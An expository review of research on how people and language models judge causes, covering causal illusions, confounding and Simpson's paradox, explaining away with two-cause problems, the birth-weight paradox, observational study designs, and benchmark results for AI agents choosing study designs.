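The last experiment is the most convincing because both versions used the same abstract rule. The easier version told people that the man in charge of the machine had just repaired it, and allowed only two letters and two numbers, so the faulty card was easy to picture. With only one of these changes, 38% answered correctly.

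People therefore don't need an ability to detect cheaters to do well on the task, though they could still have one. Sperber and colleagues allowed that people may have abilities specialised for particular subjects. Cosmides acknowledged that the experiments had not tested how such an ability develops, and students who grew up with rules and punishments have had plenty of chances to learn to spot cheaters. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called this embarrassing for cognitive science. They then set aside most of the theories, some for making no numerical predictions, though that does not show those theories are false. Critics quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) replied that the field was still far from narrowing the theories down.

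Researchers even disagree about whether the usual answer is a mistake. It makes more sense to check whether all ravens are black by looking at ravens than by searching through everything that isn't black. *Optimal data selection* argues on similar grounds that the most common card choices are rational for someone who wants evidence about how likely the rule is to be true. Sperber and colleagues calculate that if the A and the 8 are equally likely to break the rule, someone who turns over only the A will judge the rule correctly at least three times in four.

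People's ability to look for counterexamples still depends heavily on what the problem is about and how it is presented. This matters for data analysis, much of which involves looking for evidence against one's own explanation. But a single exception refutes the rule in the card task, whereas a drug can work even if many people who take it stay ill. The task also has no probabilities or confounders, so it can't show how well people judge causes from data.

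In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved for persuading others and evaluating their arguments. Persuading someone requires reasons for one's own side, so people working alone mostly find evidence for what they already believe. They do better when others can object. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil in which about three quarters of student groups solved the abstract card task, compared with about a tenth of students working alone. If their theory is right, an analyst with critical colleagues should make fewer mistakes than one without them, whatever the size of the dataset.

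*Reasoning from social information enables efficient human intelligence* argues that people can learn from very little data because they use other people to find what is relevant and to judge quickly whether it is accurate. These habits also leave people open to exploitation, and the paper suggests that language models could exploit them too.

### Seeing a cure that is not there

Experiments on contingency judgement come closer to data analysis. Participants see whether a possible cause and an outcome occur together, and judge how strongly the cause affects the outcome. Suppose 100 people fall ill and 80 of them take a new drug.

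| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 60 | 20 |
| Did not take the drug | 15 | 5 |

The standard measure is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome given cause) − P(outcome without cause)

Here ΔP = 60/80 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so people who took the drug recovered at the same rate as people who did not. ΔP is a raw comparison between treated and untreated people, so confounding can bias it. But even when nothing suggests a confounder, people who see data like these tend to think the drug works.

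Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review twenty years of their own experiments on this mistake. In a typical experiment, the participant plays a doctor and sees the records of invented patients one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and then whether the patient recovered. After 20 to 100 patients, most often 40 to 50, the participant rates the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The experimenters make the recovery rate the same with and without the drug, so the correct rating is 0.

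The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent. People see more of an effect when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do, although the drug does nothing in either case. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* gives the example of a football fan who always watches from the same armchair for luck. If the team usually wins, the armchair will seem to work. The illusion is also stronger when the cause is frequent, such as when 75% of patients take the drug instead of 25%. Either one increases the number of patients who take the drug and recover, and people give these cases too much weight. The table above has 60 such patients, and the 15 who recovered without the drug are easy to overlook.

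This may help explain why useless remedies remain popular. People take them for complaints that often go away on their own, such as back pain, and take them frequently because they seem to have no side effects. In one of the experiments, participants decided which patients would get a useless drug. When the drug always caused side effects, they used it less, saw more patients recover without it, and were less likely to believe it worked. In other studies, participants were told to give the drug to about half of the patients, in effect running a fair experiment, and they judged it accurately.

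More cases do not seem to help. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, gave 150 psychology students similar data. In every block of 48 patients, 27 of the 36 who took the drug recovered, as did 9 of the 12 who did not, so the recovery rate was again 75% either way. Half of the students rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. The average ratings were about the same, and the data were 5.4 times as likely if the extra cases had no effect as if they had one. Asking students for a new rating after every 48 patients did weaken the illusion, perhaps because it made them check their impression against the data.

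The students misread these data, which contained everything needed for the right answer, unlike a dataset with an unrecorded confounder. Their ratings may overstate the error, because on a scale from 0 to 100, random mistakes could only push the average above the correct answer of zero. Some students may also have suspected that doctors had given the drug to the sickest patients, in which case equal recovery rates would suggest that it works. But Barberia and colleagues also asked how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug, and how many without it. On average, students expected more recoveries with the drug, which neither the limits of the scale nor a suspicion about the doctors explains very well.

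People are much better at recognizing a real causal link than the absence of one. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* points out that people reliably distinguish causes that produce an outcome from those that prevent it, and are sensitive to the strength of the link. They err systematically when there is no link. Teaching people about the scientific method helps somewhat, as that paper's title indicates, and *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* reports an improvement among undergraduates after a short lesson.

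### Adjusting for a third variable

To handle confounded data, people have to compare treated and untreated cases that are alike on a third variable, as in the kidney stone example. This is harder than computing ΔP. Experiments have found that people can do it but often don't.

In Barbara Spellman's 1996 study, *Acting as Intuitive Scientists*, participants saw which of two coloured liquids each plant had received and whether it bloomed. The liquids were often given together, so one could look effective only because plants that received it had usually received the other too. Participants mostly accounted for this. Their ratings of a liquid were closer to its ΔP (the difference in blooming rate with and without it) among plants with the same exposure to the other liquid than to its ΔP among all plants.

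Klaus Fiedler and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2003, in *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference*. They told participants about men and women who applied to two universities. The data showed Simpson's paradox: the women were less successful overall but did better than the men at each university, because more of them had applied to the one that was harder to get into. Invented numbers give an idea of the pattern:

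| | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Selective university | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Less selective university | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Both | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

In the first five experiments, participants applied the overall pattern to the individual universities and judged that women did worse there too. Motivating them to be accurate did not solve the problem, nor did encouraging them to think about explanations of the right kind. Participants did better in three further experiments, in which Fiedler and colleagues made the university more noticeable and gender less so, and made it clear that the choice of university came first.

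The two sets of results are compatible because Spellman's participants knew from the start that there were two possible causes and had to rate them, while Fiedler's participants were asked about gender, and the university looked like background. Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer found something similar in *Estimating Causal Strength* (2001). Their participants took a grouping of the cases into account when its description made it a plausible cause of the outcome, and tended to ignore the same grouping when it sounded arbitrary.

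That is sensible, since whether to hold a variable fixed depends on what it causes and what causes it. But it means people adjust well only for the confounders they recognise. When a person looks at four hundred columns of hospital records, nobody points out the important one. People make mistakes even when the causes are laid out for them. In the human data used in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, people treated the presence of one of two independent causes as a sign that the other was present too.

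### The case for human intuition

Some psychologists think that experiments like these underestimate people by giving them information in an unnatural form. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made the best-known version of this argument in their 1995 paper, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In one of their problems, participants estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has the disease. In the version with percentages, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it.

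Given the percentages, many people say that a woman who tests positive has close to an 80% chance of having cancer. The same information can be given as natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. Across 15 problems of this kind, students found the answer by a correct method 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts.

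This is a large improvement from a simple change, though more than half of the answers were still wrong. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained it by proposing that human minds evolved to learn from cases met one by one, as in a natural frequency count, and not from percentages. That explanation suggests people should also do well in the causal-illusion experiments, where they meet cases one by one, but they still conclude that ineffective treatments work. People also can't tell from counts alone whether to divide patients by stone size or by swelling after the operation.

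Patricia Cheng defended people's causal judgement differently, by questioning ΔP as a standard. Suppose one drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% and another raises it from 10% to 20%. ΔP is 0.10 for both. But without the first drug, 20% of patients would have stayed ill, and the drug cured half of them. Without the second, 90% would have stayed ill, and the drug cured a ninth of them. In *From Covariation to Causation* (1997), Cheng proposed that people try to estimate the fraction cured, which she called causal power.

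The formula follows from a simple model. Let *b* be the recovery rate without the drug, and let *q* be the probability that the drug cures a patient who would otherwise have stayed ill. Then

P(recovery given drug) = b + q(1 − b)

Subtracting *b* from both sides gives ΔP = q(1 − b), and therefore

q = ΔP / (1 − b)

That is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for the first drug and 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11 for the second. Some judgements that look biased when compared with ΔP are reasonable as estimates of *q*. But when ΔP is zero, *q* is zero too (unless everyone recovers anyway, in which case the formula is undefined), so the theory doesn't justify inferring a cure from the table of 100 patients. It also assumes that everything else that helps patients recover is equally common with and without the drug. Under Cheng's theory, people should draw conclusions only from comparisons where they believe this is true. Such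 comparisons are hard to find in observational data.

Children provide the most impressive evidence. In 2001 Alison Gopnik and colleagues reported experiments with a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks, which they called "blickets", were on top of it. In one condition, block A set off the box by itself, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. In another, each block went on the box alone three times, and A set it off every time while B set it off twice. In both conditions, the box went off two of the three times B was on it. But three- and four-year-olds tended to say that B was a blicket only in the second condition. In the first, they seemed to understand that A explained the successes, which meant adjusting for a third variable after watching a handful of events.

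The children had several advantages that an analyst of hospital records lacks. They could see both possible causes, and the box responded at once and almost always the same way. Someone also chose which block to put on the box, so the children were watching an experiment. This supports Lange and Kording's view that human causal thinking is well suited to a world where people can try things out.

### From social life to large datasets

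There is good evidence that people misjudge large datasets, at least when they judge by eye, but only weak evidence that they do so because they evolved for social life. If these mistakes came from treating events as social exchanges, or from a wish to feel in control, one might expect them to be stronger when people act than when they watch. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants gave a useless drug to patients while others only watched the same sequence of cases. Both groups showed a similar illusion that the drug worked.

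There is also a simpler explanation that involves no social reasoning. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed a learning rule in the 1970s to describe how animals come to associate one event with another. After each case, the rule changes the strength of the association, V, by

αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, ΣV is the combined strength of everything present that could have predicted it, and α and β set the speed of learning. The more surprising the outcome, the more the learner's estimate changes. In simulations with a useless drug, the learner at first attributes recoveries to the drug, especially when both the drug and recovery are common, just as people do. The error fades with enough cases. Barberia and colleagues did not find this fading in their students after 288 patients, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. But it shows that a learner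 can make much the same mistake without reasoning about other minds. *Reducing the causal illusion* explains the illusion in similarly general terms, as overuse of causal thinking that usually serves people well.

The argument's reference to "large datasets" is even harder to support. Barberia and colleagues used 288 patients, an unusually large number for this kind of experiment, but only one drug and one outcome. None of the experiments described here gave people a table with hundreds of columns. People would probably do badly if they judged such a table by eye, because they would have to remember far more than anyone can, but nobody analyses a million rows this way. A spreadsheet computes ΔP exactly, and an analyst who sees 75% both with and without the drug is unlikely to conclude that it works.

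Matute and colleagues compare scientific methods to a measuring tape. People can judge lengths fairly well by eye but use a tape when buying a house, and they likewise need tools to judge causes reliably. Training gives people these tools and teaches them when to use them, but it doesn't remove the illusions. Matute and colleagues note that even scientists have superstitions in their daily lives. Most participants in the experiments were students without such tools, so their errors are a poor guide to how an epidemiologist with statistical software would do.

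Trained analysts still use intuition when they tell the software what to do. They have to decide which of four hundred columns might affect both the treatment and the outcome, and to suspect confounders that nobody recorded. Fiedler's participants had trouble with a version of this task that had only one extra variable, and they improved when the experimenters drew attention to it. Epidemiologists have learned to look for such variables and know from earlier research which ones matter for a given disease, but they may still overlook one that is unusual or specific to one hospital.

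## Language models and people on the same small causal problems

Researchers who compare people and language models on causal judgement mostly use a task that is easier than analysing data. Participants read a short text that lists the causes and only have to reason from them. The task requires no training in statistics, and it tests whether participants draw sensible conclusions when they already know what causes what.

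### Two causes of one effect

The standard version of these problems comes from a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. In one story, participants imagine a society where high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. They learn one or two facts about the society, such as that its mobility is normal, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely urbanisation is to be high. Eleven questions cover different combinations of known and unknown facts. Other stories concern the weather and the economy, but the causal graph is always C₁ → E ← C₂, so the effect is a collider.

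To see what good answers look like, suppose that half of all societies have high urbanisation, half have low interest in religion, and the two are unrelated. Each cause produces high mobility 80% of the time, and nothing else produces it.

| | Societies | With high mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 25 | 24 |
| Only high urbanisation | 25 | 20 |
| Only low interest in religion | 25 | 20 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 |

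The chance that a society's urbanisation is high is 50% before we know its mobility. If we learn that mobility is high, the chance rises to 44 out of 64, or 69%. If we then learn that interest in religion is low, the chance falls to 24 out of 44, or 55%, because low interest in religion already explains the high mobility. Psychologists call this explaining away. If interest in religion is normal instead, high urbanisation is the only explanation left, and its probability rises to 100%. Height and skill are linked in the same way among professional basketball players.

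Explaining away should happen only when the effect is known. If we don't know a society's mobility, its interest in religion gives us no information about its urbanisation, because the two causes are independent. Urbanisation is high in 25 of the 50 societies with low interest and in 25 of the other 50.

### How students answer

The comparisons with language models use ratings from 48 New York University undergraduates in Rehder and Waldmann's experiment, who learned the causal links from a description. The students sensibly rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. But they treated one cause as a sign of the other, although the causes were independent, and they explained away only weakly. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) measures explaining away by taking the rating of a cause when the effect is present and the other cause is absent,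 then subtracting its rating when the effect and the other cause are both present. The difference was about 10 points for the students, compared with 45 in the table above.

Both mistakes are common. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists them among the known errors in human causal judgement. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) write that people usually explain away, but less than the causal structure implies. One theory is that people imagine a few possible cases, starting from one in which everything is present or everything is absent. If they stop early, the two causes will seem to go together. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* fitted this theory to the ratings. The students' answers matched a chain of about four imagined cases, while those of four language models matched chains of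 26 to 44.

The format may have put the students at a disadvantage. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), failures of explaining away seem more common when people learn probabilities from a description than from experience. A language model gets nearly everything it knows from descriptions. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their ratings near the middle and narrowed the gaps between them.

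### How models answer

The four models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* are now old. GPT-3.5 violated independence more than the students did. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the causes as independent, rating each at about 50 whatever the prompt said about the other. None of them explained away fully. Gemini lowered its rating of a cause when the other was present but hardly raised it when the other was absent, while GPT-4o and Claude changed their ratings substantially only when the other was absent. An earlier version of the paper reported that Gemini violated independence more than people did and did not explain away at all. That version's prompts also gave a reason for each causal link, and it may have tested a different release of Gemini, so it is unclear what changed the result.

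Newer models do better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, and that 24 did so more than people. The count of 24 is less certain than the count of 27 because the paper gives the human level as both 0.00 and 0.09. Eight models violated independence when they had to answer with a number immediately, and most of these improved when they could reason step by step first. OpenAI's o3 explained away and did not violate independence.

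Dettki also tested how consistent the answers were by fitting a simple causal model to ten of the eleven questions and using it to predict the remaining one, where a perfect score is 1. The students scored 0.94, and the median language model scored 0.93 when answering directly. The best language model scored 0.99, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored only 0.28. So the typical language model was no more consistent than the students, even though it explained away more.

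Dettki and colleagues then made the task harder for more than 20 models. They replaced the variable names with random strings such as "epfJBd0Kh8", added irrelevant sentences, or did both, and had the models answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made them violate independence more often, though still less than people had on the original task. Step-by-step reasoning mostly restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, while Flash-Lite relied heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Nobody has tested people on the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so we don't know how students would compare.

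### Causes that the text does not mention

None of this shows that the models' ratings were more accurate. The text doesn't specify how common the causes are or how strongly they act, so no single number is correct. Researchers can check only whether the answers are consistent with each other and follow the pattern that the graph implies.

The pattern also depends on what the participant assumes about causes that the text leaves out. Dettki describes the answers with a formula known as a leaky noisy-OR, which extends Cheng's formula for causal power to two causes:

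P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b*, the "leak", is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. The table above has strengths of 0.8 and no leak. Now suppose that unmentioned causes would produce high mobility in half of all societies by themselves, so *b* = 0.5. The probability of high mobility is then 0.98 with both causes, 0.90 with one and 0.50 with neither. Given high mobility, the chance of high urbanisation is

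- 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52% if interest in religion is low
- 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 64% if it is normal

The gap shrinks from 45 points to 12, close to the students' gap. So someone who reasons perfectly but expects other causes should explain away only weakly.

A large part of the difference between people and models seems to be how they treat causes that the text does not mention. Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the listed causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to anything else, while people allowed for unlisted causes. The prompts did not say which to do. Assuming that the text is complete is reasonable for a puzzle, but allowing for other causes is safer in a hospital, where unrecorded causes are common.

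Unmentioned causes of mobility can't justify the students' other error, because urbanisation and religion would still be independent of each other. A student would have to assume a link between the two, such as city life making people less religious. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* notes that people do invent causes outside the problem, and that their answers can then be consistent with a causal graph that includes those causes. But Rehder and Waldmann varied the stories, so that for some students high urbanisation caused low mobility, and found no significant effect on the answers. This suggests that the students relied little on what they knew about cities and religion. A general habit of expecting things to go together explains the error better.

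### Causal parrots

A common objection to all such tests is that language models may give the right answers without reasoning about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains or by reading the Wikipedia article. A model learns it by reading, and will learn false statements the same way. They conjectured that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text.

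The tests included short chains of causes, some of which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 answered 5 of 15 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered all 15 when given worked examples. GPT-4's result already counted against the strongest form of the conjecture, that models only repeat causal facts from their training text, because what a Quab causes isn't written anywhere.

Later tests mostly use CLadder, a collection of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Each question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), some questions use realistic causes, some use absurd ones (the full moon affects the vaccination rate), and some use nonsense words ("zory affects gwet").

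In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names in the realistic questions with X₁, X₂ and so on. Across nine large models with publicly available weights, accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 64% to 57%, where guessing would give about 50%. In five smaller models, the drop was largest for familiar topics such as vaccines, where it was 21 points. These models had evidently been using information about vaccines from their training instead of the numbers in the question. But they had to answer in one word, and the replacement garbled some questions ("Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?"). DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3 points. Yu and Zhou did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude.

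Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that even these scores are not evidence of causal reasoning, because the program that generates the questions leaves clues in them. Many questions about treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 87% using only superficial features of the text. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph and the background conditions, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted all the probabilities, which should have made the questions unanswerable, the models still did clearly better than chance. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's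 answers from always right to almost always wrong.

These results show that CLadder is a poor test of causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models can't reason causally. A model that isn't given the causal graph can often guess it from familiar names, and one that calculates correctly will usually give the same answer as a shortcut that works. Clarke and colleagues' last experiment, which used CounterBench, a similar test with abstract names, is harder to interpret. The leading models scored 49% to 52%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. The models should have done about as well as the random forest if they had merely learned the same clues, and better if they could reason reliably about such questions.

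The random names in Dettki and colleagues' study are better evidence against the original objection. No training text describes what causes epfJBd0Kh8, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers respected independence and showed explaining away, as they had with real names. The model could still have learned the general pattern from textbooks, which discuss explaining away at length. Statistics students learn it that way too, and being able to apply it to new variables is useful regardless of its source.

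Recited facts are useful too, because they can supply the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from observational data, as Zečević and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on more text than any epidemiologist has read might suggest more confounders, provided it can detect when the usual facts don't apply to the dataset.

### When nobody supplies the graph

The tests with two causes and one effect suggest that many current models apply a given causal graph more strictly than undergraduates do. This adds little for an analyst with software, because a program can do the calculation once someone has drawn the graph. In a large dataset, the analyst has to work out the graph, which these tests don't require.

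Models do worse when they have to work out the causal graph themselves. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) tests whether models can infer what causes what from a description of which variables are correlated. Every model did worst on colliders and best on confounders. On the harder version of the test, letting models intervene on the variables raised the best accuracy on colliders to 75%, compared with 46.5% for a model trained on such questions. Models can't intervene on data that has already been collected, such as old hospital records.

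Hospital records also contain far more irrelevant information than these short texts. *METER* (2026) found that irrelevant context easily misled models when they had to identify causal relations in a passage. In Dettki and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning helped with a few irrelevant sentences, but four hundred columns are much more distracting.

Sometimes the right answer is that the data can't settle the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) defines "causal caution" as the habit of withholding a causal judgement in such cases, naming the obstacle, such as a possible confounder, and proposing a study that could overcome it. Neither people nor models can show this caution on a test where the causal graph is supplied and the answer must be a number or a yes or no.

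## Choosing a valid study design

An analyst with a real dataset has to work out the causal graph and then find a comparison that answers the question. This requires several decisions before any computation, and one bad decision can bias the answer even if the rest of the work is careful.

### Decisions before any computation

The analyst first has to decide what to estimate. "Does tutoring help?" could refer to all pupils, to pupils who already have tutors, or to pupils who would accept a free tutor from their school. The effect can differ between these groups, just as the perfect doctor's treatment helped the patients who got it and would have harmed the rest.

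Researchers also have to choose whom to compare. Patients who take a blood-pressure drug differ from people who take nothing, if only because a doctor thought they needed treatment. Comparing them with patients on another blood-pressure drug removes much of that difference, but it also changes the question from whether the drug works to whether it works better than the other one.

The choice of when to start follow-up can also bias the result. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital after a heart attack, and 100 of them die within six months. The 900 survivors come to a check-up, where half get a drug that does nothing. Over the next six months, 10% of each group die. If the analyst counts from the day patients left hospital, 45 of the 450 treated patients died (10%), against 145 of the 550 untreated ones (26%). Counting from the check-up gives 10% in both groups. The first count makes the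 drug appear to save lives only because patients had to survive six months to get it. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. To avoid it, they often describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, in which follow-up starts at random assignment, and copy its rules as closely as the records allow.

Finally, the analyst has to decide what to adjust for. The rule is to adjust for confounders but, when estimating a total effect, not for mediators or colliders. An analyst can easily break this rule for what seems like a good reason.

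### The birth-weight paradox

Babies whose mothers smoked during pregnancy are more likely to die in their first year. They also tend to weigh less at birth, and low weight strongly predicts infant death, which seems a good reason to compare babies of similar weight. Among low-weight babies, however, those of smokers die less often. In 1971 the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy took this as a reason to doubt that smoking harmed the babies. *The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz et al., 2006) reports the same pattern in US births from 1991. Infant mortality was about one and a half times as high among smokers' babies as among nonsmokers' babies overall, but about a fifth lower among those who weighed under 2,500 grams.

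The likely explanation is that birth weight is a collider. Smoking lowers it, but so do much more dangerous conditions, such as serious birth defects. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can reverse the comparison. In this example, smoking raises the risk of death for babies with and without defects, and weight has no effect on survival.

| | Deaths, mother did not smoke | Deaths, mother smoked |
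|---|---|---|
| Low weight, serious defect | 40 of 200 (20%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Low weight, no defect | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| All low-weight babies | 42 of 600 (7.0%) | 54 of 1,200 (4.5%) |
| Normal weight, no defect | 47 of 9,400 (0.5%) | 88 of 8,800 (1%) |
| All babies | 89 of 10,000 (0.9%) | 142 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

Among low-weight babies, a third of those born to non-smokers have a defect, compared with a sixth of those born to smokers. This is another case of explaining away, because if the mother of a small baby did not smoke, something else must have made the baby small, and that cause is often worse than smoking.

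The bottom row, which is not adjusted for weight, gives the correct total effect of smoking. If the hospital had recorded every defect, the analyst could also have compared smokers' and non-smokers' small babies with the same defects. But an analyst who has data only on smoking, weight and survival, and who adjusts for weight because it strongly predicts death, will get the false result that smoking protects small babies.

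### Four common designs

When a randomised trial isn't possible, researchers mostly use one of four designs.

| Design | How it works | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Compares treated and untreated units with the same recorded confounders | No important confounder is missing |
| Difference-in-differences | Subtracts the change over time in an untreated group from the change in a treated group | Without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
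| Instrumental variable | Uses something that shifts the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way | The instrument shares no causes with the outcome |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares units just above and just below a cutoff that decides who gets the treatment | Nothing else that matters changes abruptly at the cutoff |

Suppose one town lowers its speed limit and its accidents fall from 100 to 80 a year, while accidents in a similar town fall from 90 to 85. The difference-in-differences estimate is −20 − (−5) = −15 accidents a year.

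An instrumental variable needs a division. With a yes-or-no instrument Z, treatment D and outcome Y, the effect is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

One study sent letters to randomly chosen households to test whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next. If the letters raised turnout by 5 percentage points in the first election and 1 point in the second (the numbers are invented), the effect of voting is 1/5 = 0.2. This is the effect on people who voted because of the letter, known as the local average treatment effect, and it may differ from the effect on everyone else. A regression discontinuity similarly estimates the effect only for units near the cutoff, such as politicians who barely won or lost.

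An instrument's validity depends on facts about the world. In *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling*, David Card used growing up near a college as an instrument for years of education. He estimated that each extra year raised wages by about 14% (0.132 in log wages). The estimate is wrong if growing up near a college is linked to wages for other reasons, such as better-off families living near colleges. Adjusting for region and city size only partly addresses this problem.

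### How well AI agents choose a design

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 causal questions about 139 datasets from political science papers and three textbooks. The agent gets the question, the data and a description of the columns, and has to name the study design and all its components, including the controls, before estimating the effect. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) has a similar task, with more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. In *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), models design studies of real policies without being given data. The simulated datasets in *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) come with a story that implies the causal graph, and some of the questions have no answer. Du and colleagues simulated 75 datasets that each contain a statistical pitfall.

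| Test | Source of the right answer | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Published papers and textbooks | GPT-5.3, the only model tested | 81.0% for naming the design, 37.9% for the full specification |
| Acharya and colleagues, real studies | Published papers | o3, among four OpenAI models | 64.6 out of 100 for choosing the method |
| Shi and colleagues | 744 published papers | GPT-5.1 | 0.578 overall, 49.3% for choosing the statistical model |
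| Leban and colleagues, realistic exam | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% on pass-or-fail tasks |
| Du and colleagues | Simulation and a marking scheme | o4-mini, writing code | 43.0% |

The gap between 81% and 38% suggests that GPT-5.3 usually identified the right design but got its details wrong. Some of its errors matter less than others. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, it identified the design correctly but called the effect at the cutoff a local average treatment effect, a term many economists use, though the reference answer used another. Of its 33 wrong designs, 24 came from data on home visits to infants, which it classified as a randomised trial. The description did not say that the visits were random, but the data come from a randomised trial from which Jennifer Hill removed some of the treated children to create confounding. The model may have memorised the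 trial. Without those 24 cases, it named the right design in 141 of 150.

Other errors would matter in practice. In 42 cases the model left out controls that the design needed. For a study of whether gender quotas in parliament raise public health spending, it used no controls, while the reference answer had five, including each country's earlier level of democracy and oil income. Another study examined whether having more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Its instrument was the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random. GPT-5.3 missed the instrument and chose plain adjustment. But it made the birth-weight kind of mistake, controlling for a variable it should have left out, in only 10 of the 174 cases.

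Acharya and colleagues also found that models had the most trouble choosing the method and the controls. On real studies, the four OpenAI models chose the treatment and outcome correctly in most cases but the controls in only about half. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for its choice of method on real studies and 82 on both textbook and simulated ones. Models often used ordinary regression, which amounts to assuming that the recorded controls are enough.

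Hints in the question make a large difference to a model's score. Du and colleagues wrote five versions of each question, from one that names the confounder to one that only asks whether the treatment works. With code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest version and 33% on the hardest. Analyzing four hundred columns of hospital records is most like the hardest version, because no one has named the confounder for the analyst.

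Older models also did poorly when asked directly which variables were confounders. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested them on the Coronary Drug Project, a study of heart patients for which experts had published lists of confounders. The models were only slightly more likely to pick the experts' confounders than other variables, even though their training data included text about the right answers. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options changed some of their answers.

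The most worrying weakness in recent models is that they treat effects as identifiable when the data cannot identify them. This was the most common reasoning error among the twelve models that Leban and colleagues tested, although all twelve could read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models usually made the error because an instrument was available. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and a hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. Researchers can use the subsidy to estimate how irrigation affects erosion on fields that farmers irrigated because of it, but estimating the average effect over all fields requires further assumptions. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

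The main results of these five tests don't include scores for human analysts on the same tasks. Du and colleagues recruited three statistics students, but only to check the grading. When the right answer comes from a published paper, the human researchers get full marks by definition. Such a test can't show that an AI outperforms them, because it counts any design that differs from theirs as an error, even a better one. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several designs may be defensible for the same question.

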